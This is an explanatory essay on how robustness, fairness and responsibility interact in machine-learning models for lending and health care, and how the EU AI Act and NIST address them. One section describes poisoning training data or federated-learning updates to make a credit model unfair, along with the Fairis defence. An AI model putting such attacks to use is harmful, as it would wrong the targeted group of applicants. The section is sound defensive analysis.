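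These findings conflict less with the Boston study than they seem to. In two chest X-ray tasks, Parikh and colleagues found that both kinds of removal made error rates more equal with almost no loss of performance, and the milder kind did better. They think ordinary models store more information about group membership than they need, so removing some of it helps. They also suspect that earlier methods seemed to help partly because those methods left some of it in. Their X-ray test did not involve a new hospital, so it doesn't establish which kind of removal would hold up better at one.

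### Updating a model can help or hurt

Fairness can also change while a model stays in the same hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. They followed the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, and the whole study covered 1.74 million operations. They also ran a second version of each model, recalibrating it whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

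The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but it lost more for Black patients. Recalibration made it more accurate for both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened. For the readmission model, recalibration returned the accuracy gap between men and women to roughly its original size. Its accuracy gap between Black and white patients had never changed much, so fairness doesn't always drift when overall performance does.

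A gap between groups can also shrink because one group is worse off. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped men more than women and widened it again, so a hospital that tracked only the gap would have mistaken an improvement for a setback. Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update designed to improve the overall figures would tend to help them most.

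Hospitals could check each group before and after every update, but there is little research to guide them. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound and found that 27 had tested a model at a centre that supplied no training data. Only 11 had compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. No study had tested a fairness correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after the researchers had settled on the method.

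Another proposed remedy is to create artificial medical images so that models train on more examples from underrepresented groups. *FairGen* (2026) tested this on three outside collections of images and found that it improved some fairness measures but worsened others.

### Deliberate damage

Someone may also make a model unfair on purpose. An attacker who can alter training data might record creditworthy members of group B as defaulters, so that the model learns to refuse people like them. Developers often look for sabotage by checking whether overall accuracy has dropped, but an attack on a small group barely changes it. If group B were a tenth of the applicants, and an attack reduced the model's accuracy for them as much as the recession did without affecting group A, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points.

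Banks that train a model together face a related threat. In such arrangements, each bank trains on its own customers' records and sends only the resulting changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can send changes that favour one group. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose a defence that gives less influence to participants whose models are less fair. Each participant k reports its equal-opportunity gap F, between 0 and 1, and gets the weight

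(η − F of participant k) / (sum of η − F over all participants)

where η is a number slightly above 1. If three banks report gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and η is 1.01, the third bank's weight falls from a third to about 18%. The server also limits the size of each bank's changes, since otherwise an attacker could make up for a low weight by sending larger ones.

In tests with three participants and Taiwanese credit card data, Fairis gave the attacker 41% to 54% less weight than equal weighting would have, against attacks that lowered accuracy by less than four points. It failed on Adult, the American income dataset, against all but the strongest attack. The honest participants' models were already so unfair on that data that the attacker didn't stand out, and the attacker's weight was slightly more than a third.

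Reducing the attacker's weight did not always make the result fair. On the Taiwanese data, honest participants still had equal-opportunity gaps of 41 to 54 points under every method. The defence also relies on attackers to report their own gaps truthfully, which they have little reason to do. Even honest reports can mislead. If one bank approves everyone and another approves no one, each can truthfully report no gap between groups. But if 99% of group A's creditworthy applicants go to the first bank and 99% of group B's go to the second, the overall gap is 98 points.

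### When fairness makes a model steadier

Fairness can also protect a model against some changes. If a model is equally accurate for every group, changing only the sizes of the groups won't lower its overall accuracy. Worst-group training protects against such changes for the same reason.

In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that fairness is a matter of software quality. They suggest that if a correction improves COMPAS's predictions for Black defendants, courts in mostly Black areas could use the tool without a new model. Their method changes the recorded group of some people in the training data to weaken the link between group and outcome. It raised true-positive rates for disadvantaged groups by an average of 17.5%. This is a reason to expect better results where those groups are larger, unless the people there also differ in other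 ways.

In *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) tested stability more directly. They trained some models on the Adult dataset for accuracy alone and others for accuracy and a weaker link between gender and the predicted score. They then changed the share of high earners in the test data and drew 30 test sets at each level. The fairness measure varied less across test sets, relative to accuracy, in the models trained for both goals. It varied least when training accounted for the best and worst cases as well as the average.

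The experiment measured how much fairness varied, not how fair the models were, so a model that favoured men by the same amount in every test would have got a perfect score.

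## How do laws and standards separate the three?

The EU's AI Act covers robustness and fairness in separate articles and responsible conduct across several others. In the United States, NIST's framework puts all three on a single list of characteristics that a trustworthy system should have. Under both texts, meeting one standard doesn't excuse failing another.

### Separate articles, separate evidence

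Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants, places targeted job advertisements or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, from a deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model would be both.

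| Part of the Act | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use; tests against faults and attacks |
| Article 10 | Training and test data, including bias | Records of where the data came from and what they stand for; checks for bias |
| Article 9 | Risk management | A continuing record of foreseeable risks; tests against limits set in advance |
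| Article 14 | Human oversight | A design that lets a person understand, override and stop the system |
| Article 17 | The provider's quality management | Written procedures, including who is responsible for what |
| Articles 26 and 27 | The deployer's conduct | Trained overseers with real authority; logs; for some deployers, an assessment of the effects on people's rights |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its robustness clause covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. The article puts deliberate attacks, including adversarial perturbations, under cybersecurity, though researchers usually count resistance to them as robustness. A lender's duty to prepare for a recession rests mainly on the general requirement of consistent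 performance, because a recession is neither a fault nor an attack.

Article 10 contains the rule most directly relevant to distribution shift. A provider's data must reflect the geographical, behavioural and practical setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company that trained a chest X-ray model in Boston and sold it to a Spanish hospital would have to consider whether the Boston data represented Spanish patients well enough.

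Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to act on what it finds. No article requires equal approval rates or equal error rates. Other laws, including the equal treatment laws behind the Dutch and French rulings on Facebook's job adverts, determine which discrimination is illegal. Under strict conditions, the Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Without such data, they often couldn't calculate error rates by group.

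Rules on data may help secure fair results even when the data are accurate, because Article 10 also requires providers to state what they assume the data measure. The American health-care tool that underestimated Black patients' needs had accurate records of what their care cost. A developer who had to write down that "next year's cost represents the need for extra care" might have noticed the problem, and an auditor would have had a specific claim to check. This might not have been enough in an industry where everyone made the same assumption.

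The duties on conduct are more spread out. Article 9 requires providers to look for reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to continue doing so after launch. Article 17 requires them to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it dangerous. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also describe who it could harm and how those people could complain. An applicant refused credit may ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision.

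Splitting duties between companies can leave a gap if each says the other is responsible. Napolitano mentions a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, which reached the EU's Court of Justice after a person denied credit challenged the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily. The agency therefore couldn't avoid those rules by pointing out that the lender had made the final choice.

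The three standards meet again in the technical documentation, which must include the metrics the provider used for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed report is evidence about the model and about what a particular person knew before launch. If the lender's equal-opportunity gap later grew to 28 points in a recession, an investigator could see whether anyone had tested for that and who had accepted the result.

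Article 15 also has a rule about bias. When a system keeps learning after release, its biased outputs can become part of the data it learns from, and providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The drafters seem to have treated this loop as a failure of both stability and fairness, which is reasonable because the system's performance gets worse over time and may get worse for one group in particular.

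### Turning the articles into tests

Terms such as "appropriate level" give engineers little guidance, so two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to accompany the Act. Companies don't have to follow them. But once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

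The standards have taken longer than planned. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2, 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards existed.

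The first standard published in the Official Journal, on October 14, 2026, was about quality management. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month, and the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, had not yet been published in the Journal. A bank's procedures could therefore be presumed to comply with the law before any European standard provided the same presumption for its model's robustness or fairness. Procedures are easier to standardise because much the same rules for documents and internal audits can apply to a loan model and a surgical robot.

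Under the draft on bias, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting with those defined by traits listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a metric, justifies the choice and, before running any tests, sets the largest error it will tolerate. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

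It matters a great deal that a lender fixes its metric and tolerance before it sees the results. The invented lender has an equal-opportunity gap of zero and an approval gap of 24 points. If it could choose after seeing these figures, it would naturally choose equal opportunity as its metric, or it might set the tolerance for the approval gap at 25 points so that its model passed. Fixing both in advance makes this harder, though a lender with years of experience of similar models may have a fair idea of the results before the official test.

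Napolitano also reports that a provider has to show that its system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until a test finds otherwise. This affects how much uncertainty it can get away with. Suppose the lender tolerates an equal-opportunity gap of five points, and tests the model on the 600 people in group A and 300 in group B who would repay. It approves 90% of each. The usual margin of error for the difference between two shares is

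1.96 × √[TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A))/n(A) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B))/n(B)]

where n is the number of people tested in each group. Here the margin is about 4.2 points. The true gap is probably no larger than that, so the lender has shown that it is within the limit.

Now suppose the lender tests only 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the model again approves 90% of each. The margin grows to about 13 points. The measured gap is still zero, but the lender hasn't shown that the true gap is below five points. The more familiar approach assumes there is no gap unless the data prove one, so a small test would help the lender. Even if the model approved 54 of the 60 and only 24 of the 30, the ten-point gap would not be statistically significant, and the lender could report finding no evidence of bias. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the provider gives it a reason to collect more data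 about small groups.

The draft makes testing compulsory for the data and the system's output, but only recommends it for what happens to people in the real world. If a bank granted appeals mostly to people in group A, the compulsory tests would not detect the difference, because it arises after the model has produced its output.

Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit before launch. A provider may even declare that its system isn't high-risk. The lender could not do this because its credit-scoring model profiles individuals, and the exception never covers systems that do. But the lender could choose the metric, set the tolerance, run the test and judge the result itself.

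Napolitano mainly objects that the people affected can't see these choices. They have some rights to an explanation of a decision, but no right to know which fairness metric the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Global Witness could investigate Facebook by placing real adverts and checking who saw them, but a campaign group couldn't easily submit 2,000 realistic loan applications and learn who would have repaid.

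Confidentiality is easier to justify for other kinds of information. Publishing how a fraud detector works might help fraudsters, and publishing a model's parameters would help competitors. Neither reason applies much to a statement such as "we accept a five-point difference in true-positive rates between men and women". Publishing that would do little to help a dishonest applicant, though journalists would find it quite useful.

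### NIST's list of seven

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide that the agency developed over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. The 2023 version lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

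NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics on its list and draws them as the base of its diagram. Robustness and accuracy belong to this base. Fairness is one of the five characteristics that stand on it. Accountability and transparency run up the side because they relate to every other characteristic.

By making validity the base of trustworthiness, NIST rules out systems that are fair but useless. A lender that drew lots to approve half the applicants in each group would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, but its system would not be trustworthy in NIST's sense, because the draw has no connection with who will repay.

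Validation might also have caught the fault in the health-care tool. NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use". Hospitals intended to use the tool to find patients who needed extra help, so evidence that it predicted cost well did not validate it for that use. The tool therefore had a validity problem even before anyone compared Black and white patients. Unfairness can be a sign that a model predicts the wrong thing, though a valid model can also be unfair.

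Accountability, by contrast, is a means of judging all the other qualities. NIST notes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. It recommends stronger accountability where life or liberty is at stake, which applies more to a tool like COMPAS than to a film recommender. Responsibility also goes beyond record-keeping. NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose at all, which the makers of the fictional mulching machine never considered.

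NIST warns in the framework that systems whose developers have mitigated harmful biases "are not necessarily fair", since they may, for example, make existing inequalities worse. NIST distinguishes three sources of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, as when employers underpay group B. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as training data with too few people from group B. Human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output, for example if a loan officer double-checks approvals only for applicants with foreign names. A developer can collect more data to address computational and statistical bias and leave the other two unchanged.

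NIST says all three kinds of bias can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". A political dispute centres on that view of bias.

### How "AI fairness" left the American vocabulary

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside researchers and companies working with its AI Safety Institute. Earlier instructions had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of these partners. The new ones dropped all three terms and prioritized "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

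According to a notice that now precedes NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The government argued that concern for diversity had made AI less truthful. An executive order that President Trump signed the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It cited a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. An order from April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects. The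 administration argued that such rules push businesses to balance their numbers by race.

Research on fairness gives both arguments some support. A model that draws Vikings of every ethnicity gives a false answer by applying equal treatment, which is the kind of mistake Wang, Phan and colleagues test for in their work on "difference awareness". Many researchers agree that equal approval rates can be a poor target when base rates differ.

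But these are arguments for better definitions of fairness, and it is hard to see how they justify abandoning fairness altogether. Fairness researchers measured the first problem. The second argument applies to demographic parity and much less to equal opportunity, which allows approval rates to differ. A rule against only intentional discrimination would also miss the health-care tool, which nobody seems to have meant to harm Black patients.

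One researcher who worked with the institute told *Wired* that ordinary users should expect AI to become unfair, discriminatory and unsafe as a result. That prediction goes further than the evidence, since companies never had to follow the instructions or the framework, and laws against intentional discrimination in lending and hiring remained in force. More likely, fewer people will run the tests. Tests for "ideological bias" would also be difficult to substitute, because there is no agreed way to measure it, whereas anyone with the right data can calculate a false-positive rate.

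Dropping "AI fairness" matters more than dropping "responsible AI", because "AI fairness" named a particular field with its own methods. People used "responsible AI" in so many senses that a partner could have claimed almost any skill under it.

Robustness has not had this trouble. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft report that classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them, with a focus on AI agents. Its language would be familiar to any specialist, except for the new term "SI systems", which it uses for the systems it covers.

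### Super intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" ("SI") the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump said that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", and that the new term is much more accurate. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still say "AI".

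"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. In federal usage, the word now covers a formula that subtracts debts from income to score a loan application. This change could affect how people apply the standards of robustness, fairness and responsibility, though it doesn't affect what those terms mean. A loan officer may be slower to overrule a system called "super intelligence", and human oversight depends on someone being willing to overrule it.

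On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comment on a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its 2023 framework. The draft keeps the four activities that structured the original: govern, map, measure and manage.

The order to revise the framework did not mention fairness, so two passages of the 2023 text are worth comparing with the draft. The first, under "govern", gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks, which the order clearly covers. The second, under "measure", calls on organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST could delete the first and keep the second and still comply with the order. If it also deletes the second, a company could follow the whole framework without comparing its system's errors between groups.

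The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has written a 16-component framework for examining how banks use "SI", including in credit decisions. The headings include accountability, operational resilience, performance monitoring, testing and internal audit, but not fairness or bias. Lending discrimination presumably comes under "compliance", where an examiner would check the bank against what the law currently prohibits.

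## How should conflicts between the three be settled?

Laws and standards call for a lender to attend to robustness, fairness and its own conduct, but they rarely specify what to do when improving one makes another worse. The lender should first find out whether it has to choose. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish strict trade-offs, where nobody can get more of one value without sacrificing another, from tensions that exist only because of current technology or social conditions. A conflict between standards may come from limited data or methods, from a shortage of money or time, or from mathematics, and only the last kind is impossible to resolve through better engineering.

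### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Some fairness criteria conflict for mathematical reasons. If base rates differ, a lender that makes any bad loans can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. The limit that Than proved for equal error rates is part of a more general one. Let r be the error rate for everyone outside group B divided by the error rate in group B. If r is at most 1, then

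overall error rate ≥ r × lowest possible error rate in group B

Suppose the best model would misjudge 15% of group B. Letting everyone else have half of group B's error rate lowers their minimum error rate from 15% to 7.5%.

Than's other theorems concern data and methods. A small group supplies few training cases, so a model may learn the group's patterns badly even if the records are accurate and a perfect rule exists. A simple model may also be unable to represent one group's pattern, however much data it gets. Than also proves that the data needed for nearly equal error rates can grow exponentially as the lender aims for fewer errors. That result depends on comparing error rates by their ratio. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% differ by a factor of two, but the gap affects only one person in a thousand.

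Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to diagnose a particular gap. They divide each group's error rate into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best model would make with the available information. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error from using a type of model that doesn't fit the pattern. Variance is error that depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. The gap between groups is then

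|(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

Suppose a lender misjudges 10% of group A (8 points from noise, 1 from bias and 1 from variance) and 18% of group B (9 from noise, 3 from bias and 6 from variance). Of the eight-point gap, five points come from variance, which more data could reduce, two come from bias, which depends on the choice of model, and only one comes from noise.

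A developer can't observe these parts directly, but can train the model on increasingly large samples and see whether the gap shrinks. When Chen and colleagues did this with the Adult income data, the gap between the model's miss rates for high-earning women and high-earning men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

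Even noise depends on which facts are collected about each person. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help. Asking applicants better questions may therefore resolve a conflict that seems mathematically unavoidable.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between six properties, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and transparency. Some of these interactions are not trade-offs. Training a model to resist attacks tends to lower its accuracy when training data are plentiful, but may raise it when data are scarce, because it discourages the model from memorising a few examples. Teaching a text classifier to ignore swaps between words that refer to protected groups can make it both more robust and fairer.

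Sorting conflicts by their source suggests what a developer could do about each:

| Conflict | Source | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds and predictive parity, when base rates differ | Mathematics | Nothing, as long as the lender makes some bad loans |
| Equal error rates and overall accuracy, when one group is harder to predict | Mathematics, given what the lender knows | New kinds of information |
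| Overall accuracy and accuracy for a small group | Limited data or too simple a model | More cases from that group, or a more flexible model |
| Resistance to attack and accuracy on ordinary inputs | Partly methods | Better training methods |
| Thorough testing and an early launch | Time and money | A later launch or a larger budget |

Some conflicts are hard to classify. Rivas and Frank's robust income model lost accuracy under a parity limit, and this loss may be due partly to the different base rates and partly to the training method.

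### A trade-off that almost vanished

The 2023 catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues describes accuracy and fairness as interacting negatively overall. But Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no such conflict in four settings where a programme could help only some of the people who needed it. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose had too few inspectors to visit 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth case, based on public data, was an imagined programme to help 1,000 school fundraising appeals.

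The researchers compared true-positive rates, meaning the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. Before correction, this share was about 50% higher for white people than for others in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. They then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the rates without changing the number of places. This greatly reduced the disparities in all four settings, while the share of places going to people who needed them changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers chose the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later cases, so the result also held despite some change over time.

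Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that scarcity helps to explain this. When there are few places, people just above and just below the cut-off are all likely to need help. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 50 of them from group A to group B. If 60% of the people who lose a place need help, and 58% of those who gain one do, the programme reaches one fewer person in need. If the model predicts poorly for group B and only 30% of those who gain a place need help, it reaches 15 fewer. The researchers therefore expect larger trade-offs where resources are less scarce or the data are less informative about one group.

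These four cases are a good reason to measure a trade-off before accepting it, though they don't refute Than's theorems, which describe what can't be guaranteed. One conflict remains, because separate cut-offs achieve equal opportunity partly by reducing consistency between individuals.

### Four ways to choose

Suppose the lender has improved its data and methods as far as it can and still has to choose between three models. It tests them under recession conditions in which 600 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay:

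| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a recession | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved, group A | 95% | 85% | 78% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved, group B | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 25 points | 9 points | 0 points |

One method is a weighted sum, which Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, discuss as a way to rank technical solutions. The lender might use

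score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × (100 − gap)

With w at 0.5, model Z wins with 90 points. With w at 0.8, model X wins with 87. Model Y wins only if w is between about 0.69 and 0.73. The result therefore depends on the choice of w. Using a weighted sum also assumes that enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another. At 0.8, each extra point of accuracy offsets four points of unfairness, so model X wins despite its 25-point gap.

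Minimum thresholds avoid this. If the lender requires at least 82% accuracy and a gap of no more than 10 points, only model Y passes. This approach assumes that some failures are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, which fits how the EU's AI Act treats its requirements. But a threshold makes a gap of 9.9 points acceptable and one of 10.1 intolerable, and it gives the lender no reason to improve a model that has passed. Thresholds can also rule out every model, which would happen here if the lender required 85% accuracy.

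A lender that gives priority to the worst-off group would choose model Z, because the lower of its two group approval rates, 78%, is higher than the lower rate under either of the other models. Model Z makes six more loans to creditworthy people in group B than model Y does, but 42 fewer in group A, so someone who cares about total benefit would prefer model Y to model Z. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* makes a similar point about health care, where maximising total benefit, equalising outcomes and helping the worst-off most can lead to different judgements of the same algorithm. The group with the lowest approval rate also may not be the one that is worst off in life.

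The lender could also refuse to deploy any of the models. This is the right choice for the fictional mulching machine, since no improvement in its figures would make its purpose acceptable. In other cases, refusing makes sense only if the alternative is better. When Amsterdam dropped its welfare tool, it went back to caseworkers with a similar bias. If the lender's loan officers are less accurate and less fair than model Y, refusing to use it would leave applicants with worse decisions.

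These methods work better in sequence than alone. The lender can first ask whether it should automate the decision at all, then set minimum thresholds. It can then use weights or priority for the worst-off only to choose among the models that pass. If no model passes, the lender should compare the best one with its current practice before rejecting that model.

In their 2024 paper, Sanderson and colleagues borrow six further conditions from medical ethics. Anyone who overrides one value for another should have a stronger justification for the value they favour, a realistic chance of achieving their purpose, and no morally better alternative. They should also override the other value as little as possible, limit the bad effects, and treat those affected impartially. The requirement that no better alternative exists is especially useful, because it would stop the lender from choosing between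 X and Y if six more months of data on group B could produce a model as accurate as X and as fair as Y. But the conditions leave a lot to judgement. One team may justify its choice by total benefit and another by the needs of the worst-off, and both could meet all six conditions.

### Who should set the limits?

In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) argues that choices like these begin earlier than most developers think. She calls fairness, robustness and responsibility "essentially contested constructs", ideas whose meaning people continue to dispute. To measure one, somebody has to choose something observable to stand for it. For example, an employer that uses past salary to measure employee quality carries existing pay gaps into its promotions.

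People readily accept this about fairness, but Jacobs applies it to robustness too. If a company treats robustness as purely technical, it hides decisions that someone made. In the lender's case, someone decided to test for a recession but not for the closure of a town's only mine, and to count correct decisions instead of families left in debt. Calling a system "fair" under a narrow definition may also make its unequal results harder to challenge.

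Jacobs shows that these measurements contain value judgements, but does not show that everyone is equally able to make them. There is a good case for letting experts set the tolerances. Most people don't know that two attractive fairness criteria can be incompatible, or that a test on 90 people can't show that a five-point limit has been met. Experts can also apply the same limit to every lender, whereas a lender that consults its own customers may ask questions that lead them to a particular answer.

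A survey by Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, illustrates both the value and the difficulty of asking the public. They recruited 777 people online in the United States and assigned each to one scenario: mortgages, hiring, prison sentences or medical insurance. Participants repeatedly had to choose between two systems, one that did well on one quality and badly on another, and one that did the opposite. In the study, "security" meant resistance to deliberate manipulation, which is one part of robustness.

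| Choice | Prison | Mortgage | Hiring | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 75% | 68% | 78% |
| Accuracy over security | 60% | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| Security over fairness | 60% | 67% | 49% | 55% |

Bosri and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. Their statistical tests support this only for choices between fairness and privacy. Most participants put fairness first in the prison and hiring scenarios, and privacy first for mortgages and insurance. The differences between scenarios were not statistically significant for the three choices in the table.

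Many participants regarded an inaccurate decision as unfair in itself, and some saw manipulation as deliberate discrimination, so the survey does not show that the public cares little about fairness. The wording also mattered. The survey described bias as favouring people with brown hair, and one participant wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", although the two can amount to the same thing. People might have answered differently about a system that favoured white defendants. The options were also extreme, since a system with no bias came with highly incorrect results. The study cites Rodolfa and colleagues as evidence that fairness reduces performance, but they found a loss of less than one point.

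Bosri and colleagues also found that participants often had a simplified idea of how automated systems work, such as believing that they handle large amounts of data without error. This partly supports the case for experts. An expert can calculate that choosing model Z over model Y means 42 fewer good loans in one group and six more in the other, but she can't determine from technical training whether that is worth it. The Nuffield Foundation's report argues that disagreements of this kind often need political solutions, through institutions that people accept as legitimate even when they dislike a particular decision.

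It would be reasonable for experts to measure the options and rule out impossible demands, and for a regulator to set minimum standards after consulting the people affected. Lenders could then choose among the models that meet those standards and defend their choice. However, the people consulted need some power over the decision. Amsterdam asked its Participation Council for advice but went ahead when the council told it to stop.

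### Can responsible conduct be traded away?

The lender could choose X, Y or Z responsibly or carelessly, depending on whether it looked for better alternatives, recorded its reasons and was prepared to answer for the result. Responsible conduct in this narrow sense governs how people make a trade-off, and they seldom have to give it up to get more of something else. So it doesn't belong in the lender's table beside accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. The 2023 catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues leaves out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify.

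Careful procedures have drawbacks, though, most obviously delay, so more testing is not always more responsible. Suppose the lender's current model wrongly refuses 90 people a month and a new one would wrongly refuse 60. Delaying the new model for three months of extra tests would then mean 90 more wrongful refusals. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the new model has a hidden fault, which the tests would catch and which would otherwise cause 100 more wrongful refusals a month for a year. Testing then prevents 120 wrongful refusals on average, more than the delay causes. If the chance is one in twenty, testing prevents only 60, fewer than the delay causes.

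Disclosure can cause harm too. Sanderson and colleagues note that details of a system can help people game it, attack it or identify individuals in its training data. But secrecy is weak protection, because attackers can often probe a system from outside. As a compromise, Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a company give more information to those it has more reason to trust, such as an independent auditor. The lender would still answer to someone who can judge its decisions, but a refused applicant would have to rely on the auditor's word for part of the explanation.

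In both cases, the lender gives up a particular procedure, such as a longer test or full publication, but keeps its duty to decide carefully and answer for the decision. This could become true by definition. If any decision to skip a test counts as responsible as long as somebody finds a reason for it, no conflict can ever be settled against responsible conduct, and the phrase means very little. The lender can guard against this by writing down its reasons before it knows the outcome and showing them to someone outside the company who has the power to object.
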